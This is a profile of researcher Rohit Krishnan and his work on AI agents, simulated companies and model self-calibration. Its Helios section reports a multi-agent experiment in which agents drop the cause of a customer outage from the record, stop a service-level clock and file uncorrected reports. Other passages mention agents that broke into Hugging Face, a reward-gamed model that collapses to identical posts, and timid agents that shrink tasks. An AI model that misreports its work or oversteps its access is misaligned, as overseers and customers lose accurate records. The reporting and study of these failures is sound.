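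He may not be far from agreeing. *Governing AGI* ends with questions, including how liable a model's creator should be for what the model does, whether the United States should have federal AI laws, and when the government should step in. He has also become less sure that people can choose their future with AI. In *To fear AI is to fear Newton and Einstein*, he complained that talk of inevitable superintelligence treats the people building AI as "agentless flotsam". About two years later, he thought that powerful AI would inevitably spread to the leading nations and that America would lose its competitiveness if it gave the technology up.

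### X, Bluesky and the Effective Altruism Forum

Krishnan posts on X as @krishnanrohit. Upcarta preserves an early version of his profile, which read "probabilist | irreducible | etiologist" (an etiologist studies causes). The copy has no date, but the newest article beside it is from February 2023. His later profile lists a position at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and work on company world models, which are simulations of organisations built from their records.

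Krishnan's X account had about 32,100 followers in June 2026, according to an aggregator's snapshot. That is more than the newsletter's 24,000 subscribers, but following an account takes less commitment than getting regular emails. The snapshot total doesn't show who the followers are, and any who work at AI labs or in government don't necessarily agree with him, since people in those jobs also follow critics and rivals.

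Azeem Azhar and Tyler Cowen have both publicly recommended Krishnan's work. In *The AI vibe shift*, Krishnan calls Matt Clifford "my friend". Clifford wrote the British government's 2025 plan for AI.

Krishnan also has an account on the social network Bluesky and has left two comments on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name "Rohit is a Strange Loop". In one, he objected to hiding stories about the community's "drama", because they show how outsiders see the community and what biases it may have. In the other, he likened alignment to ordinary software testing, called the safety work under discussion "the right and sensible approach", and found the post's doomsday scenarios "quite speculative".

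## What is Krishnan's present role, and what research goes with it?

Krishnan was chief product officer of the data-software company Bodo in mid-2026 and probably still is. He also publishes research on AI agents and simulated companies under the name Strange Lab.

### From investing to building products

After leaving Unbound in 2023, Krishnan co-founded Fab AI and became its chief product officer. His career profile describes the product as "Expert on the shoulder" AI for advanced manufacturing, "from design to simulation", which suggests an assistant that advises engineers as they work. The entry ends in 2024 with the word "Exit" but, as with his first company, includes no buyer or price.

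He joined Bodo the same year. Bodo sells software for analysing large amounts of data. Analysts write fairly ordinary Python, a programming language most data scientists know, and the software spreads the work across many processors. The profile describes Krishnan's job as building an "AI-ready data platform", which usually means organising a company's data so that AI systems can find and use it. It also lists $25.5 million of investment in Bodo, from backers including Snowflake and Dell's venture arm.

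The evidence that Krishnan is still Bodo's chief product officer is mixed. The host of Alethios's Public Service Podcast introduced him with that title in mid-2026, and his Freethink biography still listed it in August. But his X profile in June left out Bodo and listed him as a senior fellow at Wharton. The podcast is the best of these sources because Krishnan was there and didn't correct the host. Contributor biographies can go years without an update, and a short X profile can't include everything.

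The fellowship is harder to confirm, and for now Krishnan's own profile is the only source for it. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *About Us* page listed five senior fellows in July 2026, and he wasn't one of them. But other parts of Wharton, including its Mack Institute, also appoint fellows, so his claim may well be true.

### Training a model on likes

Developers often improve language models by paying people to compare the models' answers. Because this is expensive, Krishnan and Jon Evans tried using reactions on Bluesky instead (*RLNVR*, 2025). They built a system called Walter and used it to train a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to write posts about news articles. Krishnan listed his newsletter as his affiliation, which suggests that this was a personal project.

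Raw popularity is a poor guide to quality, because a famous person's dull post will usually get more engagement than a stranger's good one. Krishnan and Evans therefore gave each past post nine points per repost, four per reply and one per like, then subtracted the author's average over about five recent posts with links. A post with 3 reposts, 2 replies and 20 likes gets 27 + 8 + 20 = 55 points. If its author averages 40, it scores 15.

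Because they couldn't publish thousands of trial posts to see how people would react, Walter compares each new post with old ones. It multiplies their similarity in meaning by the old post's success and uses the highest result as the reward. The model therefore gets the highest reward for writing a post that resembles a successful old one.

Subtracting an author's average only partly removes the advantage of fame. An author who usually gets 1,000 points and now gets 1,200 scores 200, while one who usually gets 10 and now gets 50 scores only 40, although the post did five times as well as usual. Adjusting for how much each author's results normally vary would have been fairer.

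During training, the model wrote eight posts at a time and learned from the differences between their rewards. After about 100 steps, all eight posts were identical, with just the article's title and a link. They all earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Krishnan and Evans added penalties for sameness and repetition, but together these could outweigh the reward for a good post, and the model started repeating its own instructions. They then cut the penalties by 60–75%.

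They report "significant improvements in content quality" but leave a comprehensive evaluation to later work. One of their own examples, based on an article about the American delivery company DoorDash buying its British rival Deliveroo, shows why it is needed. In the version they present as most improved, the model wrote that DoorDash was getting an offer from Deliveroo, and added, "That's like buying 3.9 billion cookies!" This is livelier than the earlier versions, but it has the deal backwards, and the reward includes no check on facts.

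### Replaying a company's decisions

Feedback on management decisions can be slower than feedback on social media. A manager who makes a bad decision may wait years for the result and never learn what the alternative would have led to. Strange Lab builds company world models to help with this. In these models, a user picks a date in a company's history, sees only what people knew by then, and tries a different decision.

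The idea is older than language models. In Strange Loop Canon's *Can we build a management flight simulator?*, Krishnan credits the phrase to John Sterman, a management scholar who wanted managers to practise on simulations as pilots do. Krishnan thinks it is practical now because companies already collect most of the necessary records. His software, Vei, works in four steps:

1. It puts emails, messages, documents and task lists into one timeline of events.
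2. From the timeline, it builds a map of the company's state, such as who is involved and which matters are open.
3. The user picks a moment and changes what someone did, for example by sending a different email.
4. Vei produces possible continuations for the user to compare.

Krishnan's main example is Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. He uses it because litigation made the company's emails public. He starts on October 30, 2001, when the executive Sherron Watkins wrote a follow-up note about accounting questions she had raised with the chairman, Ken Lay, in August. Vei compared four options. Taking the matter to the audit committee, with a copy to the auditor Arthur Andersen, ranked best on risk and trust, and keeping it private and monitoring ranked worst. A narrow internal warning and waiting for outside lawyers ranked between them.

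Krishnan is pleased that this matches common sense, but it is a weak test. Almost anyone who knows how Enron ended would rank the options the same way, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. One of his readers asked what a manager should do when a simulation contradicts intuition. A simulator would be most useful in that case, but its agreement with common sense about Enron doesn't help answer the question.

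The winning option also has a flaw that would not have shown up in Enron's own records. Andersen staff had begun shredding Enron documents a week before Watkins's note, and the firm didn't disclose this until January 2002. Sending Andersen a copy might still have been right, but a company's records rarely contain what outsiders are hiding from it.

A better test would be to hide the real events after a chosen date and see how well Vei predicts them. The saved Enron history includes those events, and Krishnan mentions running some predictive tests, but he doesn't report the scores. He compares Vei to GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote fluent but unreliable text, and calls its larger forecasts "advisory at best". Strange Lab has also built a model from American newspapers of the Civil War era that lets users try out decisions on the day before the attack on Fort Sumter.

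### Five agents and a false record

Vei can also run an invented company staffed by AI agents. In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (Strange Loop Canon, April 2026), Krishnan used it to examine whether agents that behave well on their own can still mislead people when they work together.

The company was Helios Field Services, and five agents ran its operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. They had email, chat, work orders and billing records. A customer, Clearwater Medical, had an outage, and evidence about the cause arrived over several rounds. The decisive evidence came around the fifth round, and all five agents could see it.

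By then, the cause was disappearing from the record. The finance agent had written about "release timing" without saying that somebody had decided to hold an approval. Engineering worked from finance's note and left out the hold. Operations worked from engineering's note and marked the job as monitored. The agents also stopped the clock that measured the outage against the customer's service agreement, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit and a review. They wrote five more reports after seeing the decisive evidence, without making any corrections.

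Pressure from the company's leaders made no apparent difference. When Krishnan gave the same scenario to a single agent, the record stayed accurate. He concluded that each agent was aligned on its own and that organising them as a team caused the failure.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The agents stopped the clock while giving reasons that contradicted the decision, and Krishnan writes that he would call this misconduct in a human manager. So at least one agent did something wrong by itself. The single agent also differed from the team both in working alone and in not having to rely on others' summaries. Krishnan found that the problem went away in some earlier versions when all the agents shared one document, so how information was divided may matter more than the number of agents.

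He also had to search for a scenario that produced these failures. In the other scenarios he tried, the agents stayed honest when the test looked like an invitation to lie, kept the right severity rating when the evidence was clear, and behaved well when their instructions mentioned integrity. The result is therefore good evidence that such failures can happen but poor evidence of how often they do, and the essay gives no failure rate. Krishnan suggests that agents stick to their first story and their job descriptions, but he labels this explanation as speculation.

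Shen, Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern across a broader set of tasks. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, they compared teams of aligned models with single models on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams produced work that was more useful but less aligned. This makes it less likely that Krishnan's result is specific to Helios, though it doesn't confirm his explanation.

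### New graduates who never get past the first day

On the Public Service Podcast, Krishnan described an agent as a very smart graduate student who is "very scared for their job on day one". Unlike a human recruit, an agent doesn't gain confidence or learn how the place works, because its only lasting memory is the notes it leaves itself. Its sixtieth day is therefore "basically day one with a lot of Markdown files" (a simple text format).

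Krishnan had found AI agents both intelligent and timid in his own work. In his spare time, he used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine fossil and climate databases and test whether ecosystems in different places become more alike when the climate is unstable. He limited the analysis to sea life because the land fossils had too few annotations. He thought the project would once have taken a team weeks or months, but he also found that agents favor small, respectable hypotheses, swap a hard question for an easier one, and are so reluctant to delete things that he struggles to make them clear up their own test files.

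Krishnan also called agents "hyper-aligned" and said they won't break rules, whatever they face. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a major exception, and they are also some evidence against his claim that agents are very bad at coordinating. His description fits an office agent with a narrow job better than an agent under pressure to score well.

Krishnan worries that AI will save much less office work than its developers hope if people must check everything their agents do. Most multi-agent systems today have one agent that divides a job, hands out the parts and combines the results. He thinks this works when the job divides cleanly and fails when the parts keep changing, because the agent in charge can't keep up with the other agents' mistakes.

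Krishnan would rather have AI agents bid for work. His argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much useful knowledge is local, and that prices let people act on it without sending it all to a central planner. He gives the example of an AI researcher who knows that waiting a month would bring three times as many chips. He has long used the same argument against fears of a superintelligence. He doubts that one system could ever know enough to stop needing others, and expects "a pantheon" of AI systems instead.

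This is a reasonable argument against one machine that plans everything. It is less reassuring about AI doom, because powerful systems that trade efficiently with each other could still push people aside. Hayek's argument is about how knowledge spreads and doesn't address whose interests the traders serve.

### Do models know what they can do?

A market for agents needs bidders that can accurately predict which tasks they can do. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) starts with a simple model of why this matters. In the model, a cheap agent and an expensive one can each predict whether they will succeed at a task. The cheap agent takes every task it can do, the expensive one takes the remaining tasks it can do, and the buyer doesn't pay for attempts that would fail. This is at least as good as always using one agent or always running both. But a buyer who can already predict success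 as well as the agents can gains little from asking for bids.

They asked six real models to predict their chance of fixing each of 93 bugs in one attempt and the number of tokens they would need. The bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. All six models had similar success rates, but their confidence varied widely.

| Model | Average prediction | Tasks passed | Auctions won |
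|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than they would have by giving their own average pass rate for every task. On the podcast, Krishnan suggested that models underrate themselves because their training data describes older, weaker models. That explanation would fit the GPT models but not Gemini.

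All six also underestimated how many tokens they would use. Gemini predicted about 1,800 per task and used about 56,000. The paper's main text gives the median prediction as 2% of actual use, but its appendix gives 19%, which fits the individual models' figures better.

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the predictions into bids. The buyer pays only for a success, while the model pays for its tokens either way and loses a further $2 if it fails. If p is its predicted chance of success, it breaks even when p × bid equals its token cost plus (1 − p) × penalty. The lowest bid worth making is therefore:

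bid = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

In the simulation, each model bid alone against a secret maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1. With a token cost of $0.10, a model that predicts an 80% chance of success bids about $0.63, which would win more than a third of the time. A model that predicts 63% bids about $1.33, which could never win. At this cost, a model needs to predict more than 70% to have any chance of winning. This is why GPT-5.2 won so rarely, although it could do about four-fifths of the tasks. It earned less than a cent per task, but would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could do.

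Gemini was overconfident but earned the most, 30.3 cents per task, though that figure looks too high. It won about 85% of its auctions at an average price of perhaps 58 cents and failed about a fifth of the tasks. If it won hard tasks about as often as easy ones, a $2 loss on each failure would leave roughly 7 cents per task before token costs. To earn 30 cents, it would have had to avoid most of the tasks it was going to fail, and its forecasts weren't accurate enough for that. The table may contain an error, or the calculation may have treated failures differently than described. At 7 cents, Gemini would have earned slightly less than Claude Opus 4.5, which was better calibrated.

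Fradkin and Krishnan also tried giving each model its record on the other tasks, including how over- or underconfident it had been. The average prediction rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true pass rate of 79%. But average profit barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, since a model's overall failure rate doesn't show which tasks it will fail.

A live trial on 50 of the tasks gave the market little support. Six models bidding for work solved 29, while GPT-5.2 working alone under the same limits solved 24. When Fradkin and Krishnan repeated the market, it solved 23, and a single model assigning the tasks solved 27. They say differences this small could be due to chance. They still thought the first result suggested that a second attempt by a different model helps, and on the podcast Krishnan called the value of diversity "very clear". That is too strong, because in the repeat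 six different models did no better than GPT-5.2 alone.

The tools available to a model mattered far more than the bidding. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, which the market's agents couldn't do.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the study, so its figures are for models from early 2026. Fradkin and Krishnan want developers to train models to judge their own abilities. Krishnan told the podcast that he was running more tests.
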